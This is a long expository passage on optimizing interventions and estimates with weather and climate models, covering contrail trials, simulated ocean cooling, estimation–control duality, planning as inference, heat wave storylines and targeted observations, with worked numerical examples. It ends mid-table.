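The newest airline results are from Cathay Pacific. In September, Armada and Vogler (2026) reported in *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific* that more than 80 flights had followed routes meant to avoid contrails, and that Google had used satellite analysis to estimate a roughly 40 percent reduction in warming. Their announcement describes no control group, so the estimate is weaker evidence than the American Airlines trial.

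A larger test, *Operation Blue Skies*, covers the eastern North Atlantic in the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28. On 20 to 40 days each winter, air traffic controllers will ask some flights to change altitude by up to 2,000 feet. *The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths* (McDermott, 2026) reports that hundreds of flights out of about 10,000 are likely to deviate. With so many aircraft sharing the airspace, one flight's detour can take an altitude that another needs. Earlier trials with individual flights could not measure this effect.

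### Searching through the weather model

To search for a change in the weather itself, the wrapper needs a model that accepts interventions. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* writes the model's ordinary step as $w_{t+1} = f_0(w_t)$, where $w_t$ is the state of the atmosphere, and a step with an intervention $u_t$ as

$$w_{t+1} = f(w_t, u_t)$$

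The optimizer varies the intervention $u_t$. All the weather and climate interventions below that were designed this way exist only in simulation, as does the reduction of rainfall with GenCast.

The idea is older than learned weather models. In *Controlling the global weather* (2002), the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed that people might exploit the atmosphere's sensitivity to small disturbances. This sensitivity limits forecasts, but it could in principle let a series of small, carefully chosen changes grow into a large, useful one. The proposal depends on a very good forecast, because a badly chosen disturbance would also grow.

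The same sensitivity makes the search difficult, because a slight change in the intervention can greatly change the rainfall. The 2025 comparison tested four methods that need no gradient. Random search tries candidates at random. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates the best candidates so far, while particle swarm optimization moves a group of candidates toward the best ones found. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results of earlier trials and uses it to choose the next trial.

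Each method could use between 15 and 300 runs of a conventional weather model to find a change to the wind that reduced rainfall. In the simpler task, a bubble of warm air rose and formed a rain cloud in a two-dimensional slice of atmosphere. The other task used real weather conditions over Japan and Korea from July 15, 2007, and the goal was to reduce the rain that fell over six hours in a target region about 200 kilometers across. The researchers tried both a single intervention at the start and a sequence of six. For the sequence, they used receding-horizon control, planning the remaining interventions before carrying out each one.

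Bayesian optimization gave the best results in three of the four combinations, while particle swarm optimization did better on average in the fourth, the warm-bubble task with a single intervention. Bayesian optimization's advantage was clearest with six interventions, where the search had more quantities to choose. In the warm-bubble version, its worst result from ten repetitions was better than the typical result of any other method.

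The Japanese task also showed how far the simulation was from a usable plan. Changing the wind in one grid cell, as in the simpler task, had a negligible effect, so the researchers changed it across about 10,000 square kilometers. Large changes sometimes crashed the model, so they lowered the limit on the size of the changes. They did not assume a particular device for moving the air, and said it was uncertain whether such interventions were feasible. The score included rain only inside the target region, so pushing the rain into a neighboring area would have counted as a complete success.

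### Cooling a simulated planet

Dubey and colleagues designed a longer intervention in September 2026. They warmed the entire ocean surface by 4 degrees in JAX-GCM, a physics-based model of the atmosphere that supplies gradients, and searched for a pattern of ocean cooling that would return the land to its original temperatures. They varied five numbers, the amounts of cooling in bands centered on the equator and on 20 and 45 degrees north and south.

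The search set these five amplitudes for eight days at a time. For each period it minimized

$$L = \langle d \rangle^2 + \beta \,\big\langle (d - \langle d \rangle)^2 \big\rangle + \mu\, \overline{a^2} + \lambda\, \overline{(a - a^-)^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference from the target temperature at each place on land, averaged over the period, and the angle brackets take the average over all land. The first term penalizes an error in the mean land temperature, and the second an uneven pattern of errors. The last two terms, averaged over the five bands, discourage large amplitudes $a$ and large changes from the previous period's amplitudes $a^-$.

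A computer used gradients to adjust the amplitudes 15 times, ran the model forward eight days with the result, and started again from the new state. This is a simple form of receding-horizon control, in which the program carries out each short plan in full and doesn't account for anything after it. The team left for future work a fuller version that would plan several periods ahead but commit only to the first. The program had the exact new state because the model produced it. In the real atmosphere, each plan would have to start from an estimate based on observations.

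Land temperatures reached the target in about ten weeks and then followed the normal seasons. Across ten two-year runs with different initial guesses for the amplitudes, the strategy removed an average of 92.3 percent of the land warming.

Careful placement of the cooling made a modest difference to temperature. Cooling all five bands equally reduced the mean squared temperature error by a factor of 21, while the optimized pattern reduced it by a factor of 27 with the same total effort. The team measured no benefit from changing the amplitudes every eight days rather than holding each band at its average from the optimized run. The regular replanning was therefore useful as a way to find a good pattern.

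### What the score leaves out

The 92.3 percent result used a score that included the pattern of land temperatures. Dubey and colleagues also ran the search with $\beta = 0$, so that only the mean mattered. If half the land is 3 degrees too warm and the other half 3 degrees too cold, the mean error is zero and the temperature part of the $\beta = 0$ score is perfect. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value they used to include the pattern, the same errors score 4.5.

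The mean-only search did slightly better by its own measure, removing 93.2 percent of the warming with less total cooling. But it concentrated the cooling at the equator, beneath the belt of thunderstorms that produces much of the tropics' rain, and the cooler water suppressed the storms. The intervention replaced the warmed planet's excess of equatorial rain with a shortage of similar size.

Neither score measured rainfall. The search for the right temperature pattern still brought rain, evaporation and humidity close to their original levels, and its error in equatorial rainfall was almost ten times smaller. Restoring the temperature in each place apparently also restored much of what drives rain.

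With three cooling bands instead of five, the search still removed about three quarters of the warming, but rainfall over land was no closer to normal than without any intervention. Dubey and colleagues also cite earlier simulations of reflective aerosols in the stratosphere. Those simulations had targets for the global mean temperature and two broad north-south patterns, but they did not restore rainfall until researchers added it as a target. Dubey and colleagues recommend checking how interventions affect variables outside the score. This can reveal harm only in variables that the model represents and that someone has thought to check.

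### Why gradients fail after about four weeks

The period is only eight days because chaos limits how far a useful gradient can reach. The backward calculation multiplies the effects of the time steps together. In a chaotic atmosphere the product grows exponentially, by a factor of roughly 2.7 a week in the middle latitudes, or about 7 in two weeks and 55 in four.

The effect that matters for the search does not grow this way. Cooling the ocean by a degree changes the average land temperature by a limited amount, however long the averaging period. As the period gets longer, the gradient increasingly reflects how the cooling would rearrange particular storms near the end of the run. Those storms differ from one simulation to the next, so their contribution is noise.

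Dubey and colleagues checked the gradients by raising and lowering each band's temperature by a degree and rerunning the model. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.91 over 7 days, 0.87 over 14 and 0.49 over 28. They also calculated gradients from twelve different starting states. Over 14 days, a single gradient typically pointed 9 degrees away from the average direction, so following it would lose about 1 percent of the possible improvement. Over 28 days, the angle was 41 degrees and the loss was 24 percent. In eight of the twelve 28-day cases, the gradient had the wrong sign for at least one band.

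A direction 41 degrees off still leads mostly downhill, which may explain why control failed later than the gradients did. In a run with 30-day periods, noise exceeded the useful signal in 20 of 24 periods, yet the search removed 95 percent of the warming. With 50-day periods, it removed 46 percent. Short periods avoid the problem, even in a run that lasts for years, because the computer never carries a gradient from one period into another.

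### From one model to another

A strategy that works in one model may depend on that model's peculiarities. Dubey and colleagues therefore replayed the JAX-GCM cooling in NeuralGCM and in LUCIE, a purely learned climate model, without optimizing it further. In both models, it restored temperature and rainfall patterns better than a uniform 4-degree cooling did.

The strategy reduced the mean squared temperature error by a factor of 22 in NeuralGCM but only 2.3 in LUCIE. In LUCIE, the land had warmed by just 1.8 degrees in response to the 4-degree warmer ocean, compared with nearly 4 degrees in the other two models. JAX-GCM and NeuralGCM agreed closely, but they are not fully independent because both calculate large-scale air movements with the same core program.

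The search set sea surface temperatures directly in the models, without simulating a way to produce the cooling. A real program would have to brighten clouds or spread aerosols in the stratosphere, and the ocean would respond in ways that the simulations omit.

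## The same equation read as estimation and as control

In the one-number example of 4D-Var, the model doubled a state $x$, the background value was 10, and an instrument measured the doubled value as 24. The best fit was $x = 11$. Now suppose that an engineer knows the state to be exactly 10 and can push it to $10 + d$ at a cost of $d^2$. Nobody has measured 24. It is the doubled value the engineer would like to see, and a miss costs a quarter of its square. The total cost is

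$$d^2 + \frac{(24 - 2(10 + d))^2}{4}$$

Substituting $x = 10 + d$ gives the cost function of the fit, so the minimum is the same, with a push of 1, a state of 11, an outcome of 22 and a cost of 2. Gradient descent from 10 also takes the same steps, through 10.4, 10.64 and 10.784. But in the fit a belief moved from 10 to 11, while here the engineer's belief is correct from the start and the state itself moves.

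The coefficients also change meaning. In the fit, the 4 under the fraction is the variance of the instrument's errors, which somebody could check against a better instrument. In the engineer's problem, it sets how much a miss matters compared with effort, and no measurement could show it to be wrong. Replacing the 4 with a 1 moves the answer to 11.6 in both problems, but a forecaster would need a more precise instrument to justify the change, while an engineer would only need to care more about reaching 24.

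The parts can also be combined uselessly. Suppose the state is 10, no one can change it, and someone enters the desired outcome of 24 as if it were a measurement. The search again returns 11 and predicts an outcome of 22, but the actual outcome will be 20. This is wishful thinking, because the desire changed the estimate but not the state.

### What Kalman proved

Estimation and control share much of their mathematics. In 1960, Rudolf Kalman stated a principle of duality between them for linear systems, in which each rate of change is a weighted sum of the current values. *Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control* (Kim and Mehta, 2024) traces the principle's history up to the present.

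On the estimation side is the Kalman filter, which tracks a changing state by correcting its estimate as noisy measurements arrive. On the control side is the linear-quadratic regulator, which pushes a changing state toward a target while keeping down the squared deviations and the squared effort. The filter depends on $\Sigma$, the variance of the estimate's error. The regulator depends on $V$, which measures how much future cost a deviation will cause even under the best control. For a state with one number, they obey

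$$\frac{d\Sigma}{dt} = q + 2a\Sigma - \frac{h^2}{r}\Sigma^2 \qquad\qquad -\frac{dV}{dt} = q + 2aV - \frac{b^2}{r}V^2$$

Both equations are forms of the Riccati equation, and in both, $a$ is the rate at which the state grows when left alone. For the filter, $q$ is the variance that random disturbances add per unit of time, $h$ is the instrument's sensitivity, and $r$ is the strength of its noise. For the regulator, $q$ is the penalty on deviations, $b$ is the strength of a push, and $r$ is the penalty on effort. The minus sign on the right means that the regulator's equation runs backward from a deadline, while the filter's runs forward from the first measurement.

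For example, suppose a buoy drifts at random, and the variance of its position grows by 1 square kilometer per hour. A tracker follows it with noisy readings, whose average over an hour has an error variance of 4 square kilometers. With $a = 0$ and $h = 1$, the variance of the estimate settles at 2 square kilometers, where $1 - \Sigma^2/4 = 0$. The filter then moves its estimate toward the readings at a rate of $h\Sigma/r$, which is half the gap between them per hour.

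Now suppose a ship has to hold its position. The penalty is $x^2$ per hour for being $x$ kilometers away, plus $4u^2$ per hour for moving at $u$ kilometers per hour. With a distant deadline, $V$ again settles at 2, the same value that determined how much the tracker should trust its readings. Here it determines how fast the ship should return. The best policy is to head back at half the remaining distance per hour, so a ship 2 kilometers away should travel at 1 kilometer per hour.

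When the state is a vector, $a$, $b$, $h$, $q$ and $r$ become matrices. The following table gives in words the correspondence that Todorov set out in *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008).

| Regulator | Filter |
|---|---|
| Future cost of a deviation | Variance of the estimate's error |
| How the state evolves | The same matrix, transposed |
| How inputs push the state | How the state shows up in measurements, transposed |
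| Price of effort | Strength of instrument noise |
| Price of a deviation | Strength of random disturbances |
| Time left until the deadline | Time since the start |

Two problems are dual if a fixed translation like this one turns the solution of either into the solution of the other. The dual problem usually involves a different system, because transposing a matrix of influences reverses their direction. If temperature affects wind in the original system, wind affects temperature in its dual. The buoy and the ship look so alike only because a single number is its own transpose.

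The translation also pairs observability with controllability. A system is observable if its outputs determine its starting state, and controllable if suitable inputs can bring it to zero from any starting state. A linear system is observable exactly when its dual is controllable. Results about one kind of problem can therefore be used to answer questions about the other, which is why Kim and Mehta use control theory to study whether a filter eventually recovers from a bad first guess.

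The "control" in a dual problem need not push anything. Kim and Mehta work through a general case that includes the one-number example. Let the estimate be $w$ times the reading plus $(1 - 2w)$ times the background value. Its expected squared error is

$$(1 - 2w)^2 + 4w^2$$

A control engineer would recognize this cost function. A quantity starts at 1, a push of $w$ lowers it by $2w$, and the cost function penalizes both the amount that remains and the effort of pushing. The best push is $w = 1/4$, which makes the estimate 24/4 + 10/2 = 11. This controller has only set the weight given to a reading that was already recorded.

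A second form of duality, which goes back to Bryson and Frazier in 1963 and Mortensen in 1968, is closer to 4D-Var. In this form, the control stands for the unknown disturbances that struck the system. Todorov proves a version of this duality for nonlinear systems. If the control problem penalizes each push according to how improbable it would be as a random disturbance, and each position according to how improbable it makes the measurements, then the most probable path is also the one that a controller would steer to minimize the total penalty. For example, an investigator reconstructing the track of a drifting ship looks for the most likely gusts and currents that explain its recorded positions. A captain who wants to pass through the same positions looks for the rudder movements with the lowest penalty. The two calculations can return the same track, even though the investigator is inferring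 past disturbances and the captain is choosing future movements.

The match is more limited when the control problem involves chance. Todorov could find estimation duals only for control problems in which pushes and random disturbances act on the state in the same way, and in which pushes are penalized less where disturbances are stronger. The estimation problems are not similarly restricted. Todorov also called Kalman's original pairing an artifact of the linear case. Kim and Mehta disagree, and attribute the difficulty of extending it to the reversal of time, because the dual problem runs backward but a filter may use only the measurements that have arrived so far. Kim, Taghvaei and colleagues (2018), in *An Approach to Duality in Nonlinear Filtering*, extended the pairing to systems that jump at random among finitely many states, and Kim and Mehta describe a more general extension.

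Data assimilation grew out of control theory. François-Xavier Le Dimet and Olivier Talagrand set out the variational method for meteorologists in 1986, using the mathematics of optimal control. Mathematicians still use the vocabulary of control. Gräßle and Marquardt (2024), in *A time adaptive optimal control approach for 4D-var data assimilation problems*, call the estimated starting state the control, although nobody can change a past state of the atmosphere. None of the duality theorems has a term for what happens after the solution is computed.

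### Why planning is more than inference

If estimation and control share the same equations, a program might plan by inference alone. It would assume that it succeeded and infer which actions probably led to that success. Researchers call this planning as inference, or control as inference. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), part of its appeal is that every new method of approximate inference becomes a possible planning method.

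*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) extends the idea to graded rewards by making the probability of "success" proportional to the exponential of the reward. This works well when actions have deterministic results, but when results depend on chance, the inference favors lucky outcomes as well as good actions.

Suppose that a safe action pays 1, while a gamble pays 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The expected reward is 1 for the safe action and 0.9 for the gamble, so a planner that maximizes expected reward should play safe. The expected exponentiated rewards favor the gamble:

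$$e^1 \approx 2.72 \qquad\qquad 0.3\,e^3 + 0.7\,e^0 \approx 6.73$$

If the two actions start out equally likely, conditioning on success gives the gamble a probability of 6.73/(6.73 + 2.72), or 71 percent. The same conditioning implies that the gamble, if taken, paid off with a probability of 90 percent, because 6.03 of the 6.73 comes from the winning case.

These conclusions would be sound if somebody had chosen between the actions by tossing a coin and a success of this kind had followed, since a winning gamble would then be the most likely explanation. They are a poor guide to choosing what to do next, because the gamble will still succeed only 30 percent of the time. Levine warns that an agent planning this way may take extreme risks for any chance of a high reward, because the method assumes unrealistic control over events. Researchers call this error optimistic inference.

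A wrapper that uses a weather model with random inputs to plan cloud seeding could make the same mistake if it chose those inputs along with the plan. It could pick random numbers for which the storm happens to miss the city, and the seeding plan would appear to have kept the city dry. Varying only the plan and averaging over the random inputs prevents this. When estimating yesterday's weather, however, it is reasonable to infer how chance events turned out, because they have already happened and the observations are evidence of their outcomes.

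The usual way to analyze the error is to write the inference as the minimization of a quantity called variational free energy. For a single choice between actions that start out equally likely, it amounts to

$$F = -\,\mathbb{E}_q[R] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{q(a)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(o \mid a)\,\|\,p(o \mid a)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{H}[q(a)]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $a$ the action and $o$ the outcome. The predictor supplies the probabilities $p$, while the probabilities $q$ can be varied to minimize $F$. The first term favors high rewards. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes assuming probabilities that differ from the predictor's. The last term contains the entropy of the action probabilities, which is zero when one action is certain and grows as the probabilities become more even, so minimizing $F$ favors spreading probability across several actions.

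In the example, raising the assumed chance of winning from 30 to 90 percent increases the gamble's expected reward from 0.9 to 2.69 and adds a penalty of only 0.78. The gamble's score therefore rises from 0.9 to 1.91, compared with 1 for the safe action.

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku et al., 2024) showed that planning needs a different entropy term from ordinary inference. Two papers from 2026 express the difference as a correction that adds the entropy of the actions back to $F$, which cancels the last term. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk et al., 2026) presents the correction as the remedy for optimistic inference and describes the result as maximizing expected reward. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) explains that the correction stops a planner from counting noise in an action's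 favor when the action does not control it.

The correction alone does not fix the example, because the penalty for assumed luck stays as low as before. The assumed odds must also equal the predictor's, a constraint that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues identify in Levine's remedy. The table applies the formula to the two actions.

| Method | Probability of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 71% |
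| Entropy correction only | 100% |
| Predictor's odds only | 48% |
| Both | 0% |

With the correction alone, the program always chooses the higher-scoring action, which is still the gamble. With the predictor's odds alone, the scores are the true values, 0.9 and 1, but the entropy term keeps the choice nearly even. With both changes, the formula reduces to expected reward and the program always chooses the safe action. Nuijten and colleagues' description is therefore right when the predictor's odds are imposed. Their general theorem leaves the odds free and scores actions by exponentiated preferences, so the gamble still scores higher.

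Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues recover expected reward in a different way. They multiply all rewards by a number $\lambda$ before exponentiating and divide the final score by $\lambda$. A smaller $\lambda$ penalizes assumed luck more heavily relative to reward. The gamble's score falls from 1.91 at $\lambda = 1$ to 1.43 at 0.5 and just under 1 at 0.1, and it approaches the true expected reward of 0.9 as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The safe action scores 1 at every $\lambda$, so it scores higher than the gamble once $\lambda$ is below about 0.1.

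Exponentiation causes no error if the goal is all-or-nothing and the program chooses a single action. The expected reward is then the probability of success, and ranking actions by that probability is correct. Wiblin's objection to Bengio's plans involves a query of this kind, so an agent built that way would not make this particular error.

Planning also differs from inference in that later choices can depend on what happens first. Nuijten and de Vries describe a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. If both are equally likely, the plans "enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" each fail half the time, but a plan to enter and then take whichever passage is open always works. A program that scores only fixed sequences will therefore undervalue the short route. Replanning after each step doesn't fully solve this, because the program may never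 enter the route.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested this difference. Their method, which lets later actions respond to events, earned a reward of 1. A method that scored fixed sequences of actions earned 0.33, even though it replanned as it went, because it chose actions that made its surroundings more predictable but earned less reward. They also compared several kinds of inference on 5,000 small random decision problems. Their approximate planning method beat even exact versions of the alternatives when outcomes were highly random, but exact searches for the single most probable plan did better when outcomes were nearly certain.

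The gain from the entropy correction can be small. Nuijten and colleagues added it to ordinary inference in three grid worlds. The success rate rose from 51.9 to 54.5 percent in one, which was within the margin of error, and from 1.2 to 5.5 percent in another. It did not change in the third. Terms that reward gathering information helped much more.

If the model contains no chance, the most probable successful plan is also the best plan. The engineer's push matched the fit exactly because doubling a number involves no chance, so there were no lucky outcomes to infer.

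### Direction of fit

An example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) illustrates the difference between estimation and control. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and changing the list would not fix it. If the detective writes butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and he should correct it.

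John Searle later developed this contrast under the name "direction of fit". In his account, assertions and beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while orders, desires and intentions are supposed to get the world to fit them. In the one-number example, the estimate of 11 is supposed to fit the world, and the reading of 24 is evidence of what the world was like. The engineer's 24 is a target, like an item on a shopping list, and the push is an attempt to reach it. Wishful thinking mistakes a target for evidence.

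This suggests three questions to ask about any search:

1. Does the free variable stand for something already settled, or for something that someone can still choose?
2. Is the target a record of what happened, or a wish?
3. Does an actuator carry the answer into the world?

A search is clearly epistemic if it looks for a settled fact, its target is a recorded observation, and it has no actuator. It is clearly interventional if it looks for a choice, its target is a desired outcome, and an actuator carries out the choice. Some of the earlier examples fall between the two.

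| Search | Free variable | Target | Actuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4D-Var | A past state of the atmosphere | Record | None |
| Contrail avoidance | A flight's route | Wish | Dispatchers and pilots |
| Ocean cooling in JAX-GCM | An amount of cooling | Wish | None outside the simulation |
| Wind forecast trained on the power bill | The figure the forecaster reports | Wish | The operator who buys power |
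| Wishful thinking | The present state | Wish entered as a record | None |

The simulated cooling has an interventional objective but no real actuator. The wind forecast has both an interventional objective and a real actuator, although it looks like a description of tomorrow's weather.

Whether a target is a record or a goal depends on how a mismatch should be corrected, not on where the target came from. Suppose an autopilot is following a track that a satellite receiver recorded yesterday. The track is a goal, even though it consists of measurements, because the autopilot should move the ship if it is off the track. An investigator reconstructing yesterday's voyage would use the same track as a record, and should change the reconstruction if it doesn't match.

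An actuator, in the sense of the test, makes the chosen value true, as a pilot does by flying the planned route. An estimate can have effects without an actuator. A 4D-Var analysis provides the starting state for a forecast, which may lead a mayor to evacuate a town, but nothing sets the atmosphere to the values in the analysis. People can be actuators, although unreliable ones, like the dispatchers in the American Airlines trial who seldom released the contrail-avoiding plan.

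### Whether the difference is only in the use

One objection is that all three questions are about how people use a search, so the algorithm itself is neither epistemic nor interventional. This is correct for the one-number example, because the same program computes the fit, the push and the wishful estimate, and nobody could tell from the code which one it was computing.

How a system uses the equation is still a fact about the system, and an experiment can reveal it. If the state in the fit had been one unit lower, the instrument would have read about 22 instead of 24. If the engineer's state had started at 9 instead of 10, the target would have stayed at 24 and the best push would have grown from 1 to 1.5. A thermometer and a thermostat differ in the same way. When a window lets cold air into the room, the thermometer's reading falls, while the thermostat's setting does not change and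 the heater runs longer.

The objection is also weaker when the outcome depends on chance, because the algorithms then differ. An estimator should infer the random outcomes from observations, while a planner has to keep the probabilities the predictor gives and allow for choices that depend on later events. An inspector who found a program adjusting a weather model's random inputs to match a desired outcome would have found a planning error, whatever the program's users intended.

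For a deterministic model, though, an inspector can't tell from the code alone whether the system estimates or controls, and also has to check where the target comes from and what receives the answer. Replacing a file of measurements with a file of desired values and connecting the output to a motor would turn an estimator into a controller without changing the search code. A claim that a system only estimates therefore depends partly on its connections, and needs checking again whenever they change.

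## Searches that mix the two kinds

4D-Var varies a description of the atmosphere and scores how well it agrees with the evidence, while a power scheduler varies something in the world and scores the expected result. What to vary and what to score are separate choices, so two other combinations are possible.

| | Score: knowledge | Score: outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Vary a description** | Fit a past state of the atmosphere to observations | Look for the starting state that leads to the worst heat wave |
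| **Vary something in the world** | Send an aircraft where a measurement would teach forecasters the most | Commit power for tomorrow at the lowest expected cost |

A search for the worst heat wave can be benign, and a search for the most informative measurement can be harmful, despite how they sound.

### A worse heat wave than the real one

In June 2021, a heat wave in the Pacific Northwest raised the temperature in Lytton, Canada, to 49.6°C, 4.6 degrees above the country's previous record. People preparing for the next heat wave need to know how much hotter it could have been in 2021. In *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, Whittaker and Di Luca (2025) tried to find out using NeuralGCM, the partly learned model that Hakim's team used to reconstruct the weather of 2015. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how an extreme event could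 unfold.

Researchers usually build storylines by running a model many times with small random differences and studying the most extreme runs. Whittaker and Di Luca used gradients instead. They took the ERA5 state for June 21, eight days before the peak, and ran the model forward for 11 days. They then adjusted the starting state to minimize

$$\beta\,\frac{T_{\text{ref}}}{\bar{T}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \left(\frac{\Delta x_i}{\Delta x_{\text{ref},i}}\right)^2$$

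Here $\bar{T}$ is the average temperature near the ground in the target region over the last five days, and $T_{\text{ref}}$ is a constant, so the first term falls as the heat wave gets hotter. The second term penalizes each change $\Delta x_i$ to the starting temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities, measured relative to a reference size. The weights $\beta$ and $\lambda_i$ set how much each part counts. The 4D-Var cost function also combines such a penalty with a term calculated from the forecast, but that term falls as the forecast gets closer to the measurements rather than hotter.

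After 75 rounds, the simulated temperature peaked at 38.9°C. The heat wave was up to 3.7 degrees more intense than the most extreme of 75 ordinary runs. It also had stronger high pressure overhead and drier air, which fits the way such heat waves develop.

The largest changes to the starting state were about 5 degrees in temperature and 5.6 meters per second in the east–west wind. The ordinary runs differed from their average by more, up to 7.6 degrees and 12.7 meters per second, although those differences came from random inputs to the neural network.

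Even if each quantity stays within these ranges, the combination may be unlikely. In 4D-Var, the matrix $B$ makes the penalty larger for less probable changes. The penalty in the heat wave study instead compares each change with the average size of the quantity and uses weights that the researchers chose. The result therefore shows how hot a heat wave the model can produce, but not how probable such heat was.

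Whittaker and Di Luca recommend testing the altered starting states in a conventional weather model to see whether the extra heat depends on peculiarities of NeuralGCM. They think their estimate may be too low, because NeuralGCM leaves out how dry soil intensifies heat. By their count, 50 rounds of the search, which already produced more heat than any ordinary run, take a third less computation than the 75 ordinary runs. But each round needs a backward calculation as well as a forecast, so the actual reduction is smaller, if there is any.

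The score ranks simulated worlds by severity because the study asked about severity, not because anyone wanted a hotter June. An engineer might similarly search for the smallest load that would break a bridge design. In the three-part test of free variable, target and actuator, the free variable is a past state, the target is neither a recorded observation nor a desired outcome, and there is no actuator. The result is a fact about the model, which is how severe a heat wave it can produce from a state this close to the real one.

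A similar calculation can also help someone who wants a particular outcome. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to a model's starting data can steer its forecast toward a chosen false event. A search for a bad outcome can therefore be a study of risk or part of an attack, depending on how someone uses the result.

### Where a measurement would help most

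Forecasters can also search for bad outcomes to decide what to measure. In targeted observation, they send aircraft, drones or balloons where new data should improve a forecast most. One way to find these places is to search for the errors in the starting state that would most reduce the forecast's accuracy.

Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, did this for five-day forecasts of 12 tropical cyclones in the western North Pacific. Their predictor was FuXi, a learned model trained on ERA5. For each storm, they looked for the error $x_0$ that solves

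$$\max_{x_0}\; \big\| M_t(X_0 + x_0) - M_t(X_0) \big\|_{D_1} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_0\|_{D_2} \le \delta$$

$X_0$ is the estimated starting state, and $M_t$ runs the forecast for five days. The search compares a forecast from the estimate with a forecast from an altered version of it. The double bars measure the size of a difference as energy, combining wind, temperature and pressure. $D_1$ is a 10-degree square around the storm's forecast position, and $D_2$ covers most of the western North Pacific and parts of Asia. The limit $\delta$ keeps the alteration to roughly the size of the errors in a real analysis.

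FuXi's unaltered forecast for Typhoon Chanthu stayed within 100 kilometers of the real track for all five days. The worst error the search found moved the forecast track by more than 1,400 kilometers, toward southern China. The same error also moved the track by more than 1,400 kilometers in WRF, a conventional weather model. Random errors of the same size grew less in both models. The WRF result suggests that the search found a real sensitivity of the atmosphere rather than a quirk of FuXi. The heat wave study still lacks this kind of check.

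The sensitive places depended on the storm and the length of the forecast. For a one-day forecast of Chanthu, they were close to the storm's center. For a five-day forecast, they extended more than 2,000 kilometers away, to a trough of low pressure over western China. For Typhoon Chan-hom, errors near the center harmed the forecast most, even at five days. In the three storms that the team examined region by region, errors in one region displaced the track much less than errors in all regions together. A single flight to the most sensitive region might therefore leave much of the track error uncorrected.

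Pu and colleagues left tests with actual measurements to a follow-up study. They cite 2025 work that used FuXi to target observations for 24-hour forecasts and notably improved the predicted tracks.

Balloons already take part in targeted campaigns. WindBorne, a company whose balloons can drift for weeks, made 1,627 flights over the North Pacific during the 2025–26 season of Atmospheric River Reconnaissance, which studies long bands of moist air. When opportunities arose, WindBorne and the campaign's team decided together where the balloons should take measurements.

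Extra data of this kind can improve forecasts. Hutchinson, Sushko and colleagues (2024), in *WindBorne Global Sounding Balloons*, reran a NOAA forecast model with data from 169 balloons and reduced errors in cyclone tracks by up to 18 percent. According to NOAA's *New drone data improves hurricane intensity forecasts*, data from small drones can make hurricane intensity forecasts 10 percent more accurate. Both figures compare forecasts with and without the extra data, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right places to collect it.

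### Expected information gain

A sensitive place is worth a flight only if forecasters are unsure what they will find there. If ships and satellites already cover it well, another reading adds little. Statisticians take both sensitivity and uncertainty into account with the expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 as a way to choose between experiments. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, defines it as

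$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H(\Theta) - H(\Theta \mid Y, \xi)$$

where $\Theta$ is the unknown quantity, $\xi$ is the design of the experiment and $Y$ is its result. Measured in bits, the entropy $H$ is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The expected information gain is the amount by which the experiment should reduce uncertainty, averaged over its possible results. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) points out that this equals the mutual information between the unknown and the result, which is symmetric. We can therefore also calculate it as the uncertainty about the result minus the part that would remain if we already knew $\Theta$.

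Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, and an aircraft can take a reading at one of three places. The reading will point to either the northern or the southern path.

| Place | Chance that the reading is right | Uncertainty left | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distant trough | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| The edge of the storm | 60% | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
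| A patch of turbulence | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The aircraft should go to the trough. If forecasters were already 95 percent sure that the storm would pass to the north, the same flight would gain only 0.12 bits.

The readings are equally unpredictable in all three places, since each is as likely to point north as south. A program that looked for the most unpredictable readings would therefore not favor the trough over the turbulence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this fault in agents that maximize the entropy of their observations. Noise distracts these agents, but not agents that maximize expected information gain.

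Information gain does not measure how useful the information is. In the example of the town with a wind farm, if low wind has a 50% chance, a perfect forecast would remove one bit of uncertainty. It would also cut the expected bill from $2,400 to $1,800, because the operator could commit 80 MW when the wind will be low and only 40 MW otherwise. If emergency power cost the same $30 as power committed in advance, the forecast would still remove one bit of uncertainty, but it would save no money.

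### Agents that look before they choose

An agent can use expected information gain to decide when to investigate before acting. Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats perception and action as two ways to reduce surprise. It scores a plan $u$ by its expected free energy, which should be as low as possible. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, divide it into three parts:

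$$G(u) = \text{risk} + \text{ambiguity} - \text{novelty}$$

Risk measures how much the plan's predicted states differ from the states the agent prefers. Ambiguity measures how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the state. Novelty is the expected information gain about unknown features of the environment.

The team tested several planning methods in a T-shaped maze, running each for 200 episodes. One of the two arms contains a reward, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which one. An agent that goes straight to an arm has to guess.

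| Planning method | Has a term for information | Visited the cue | Reached the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's new method | Yes | 100% | 100% |
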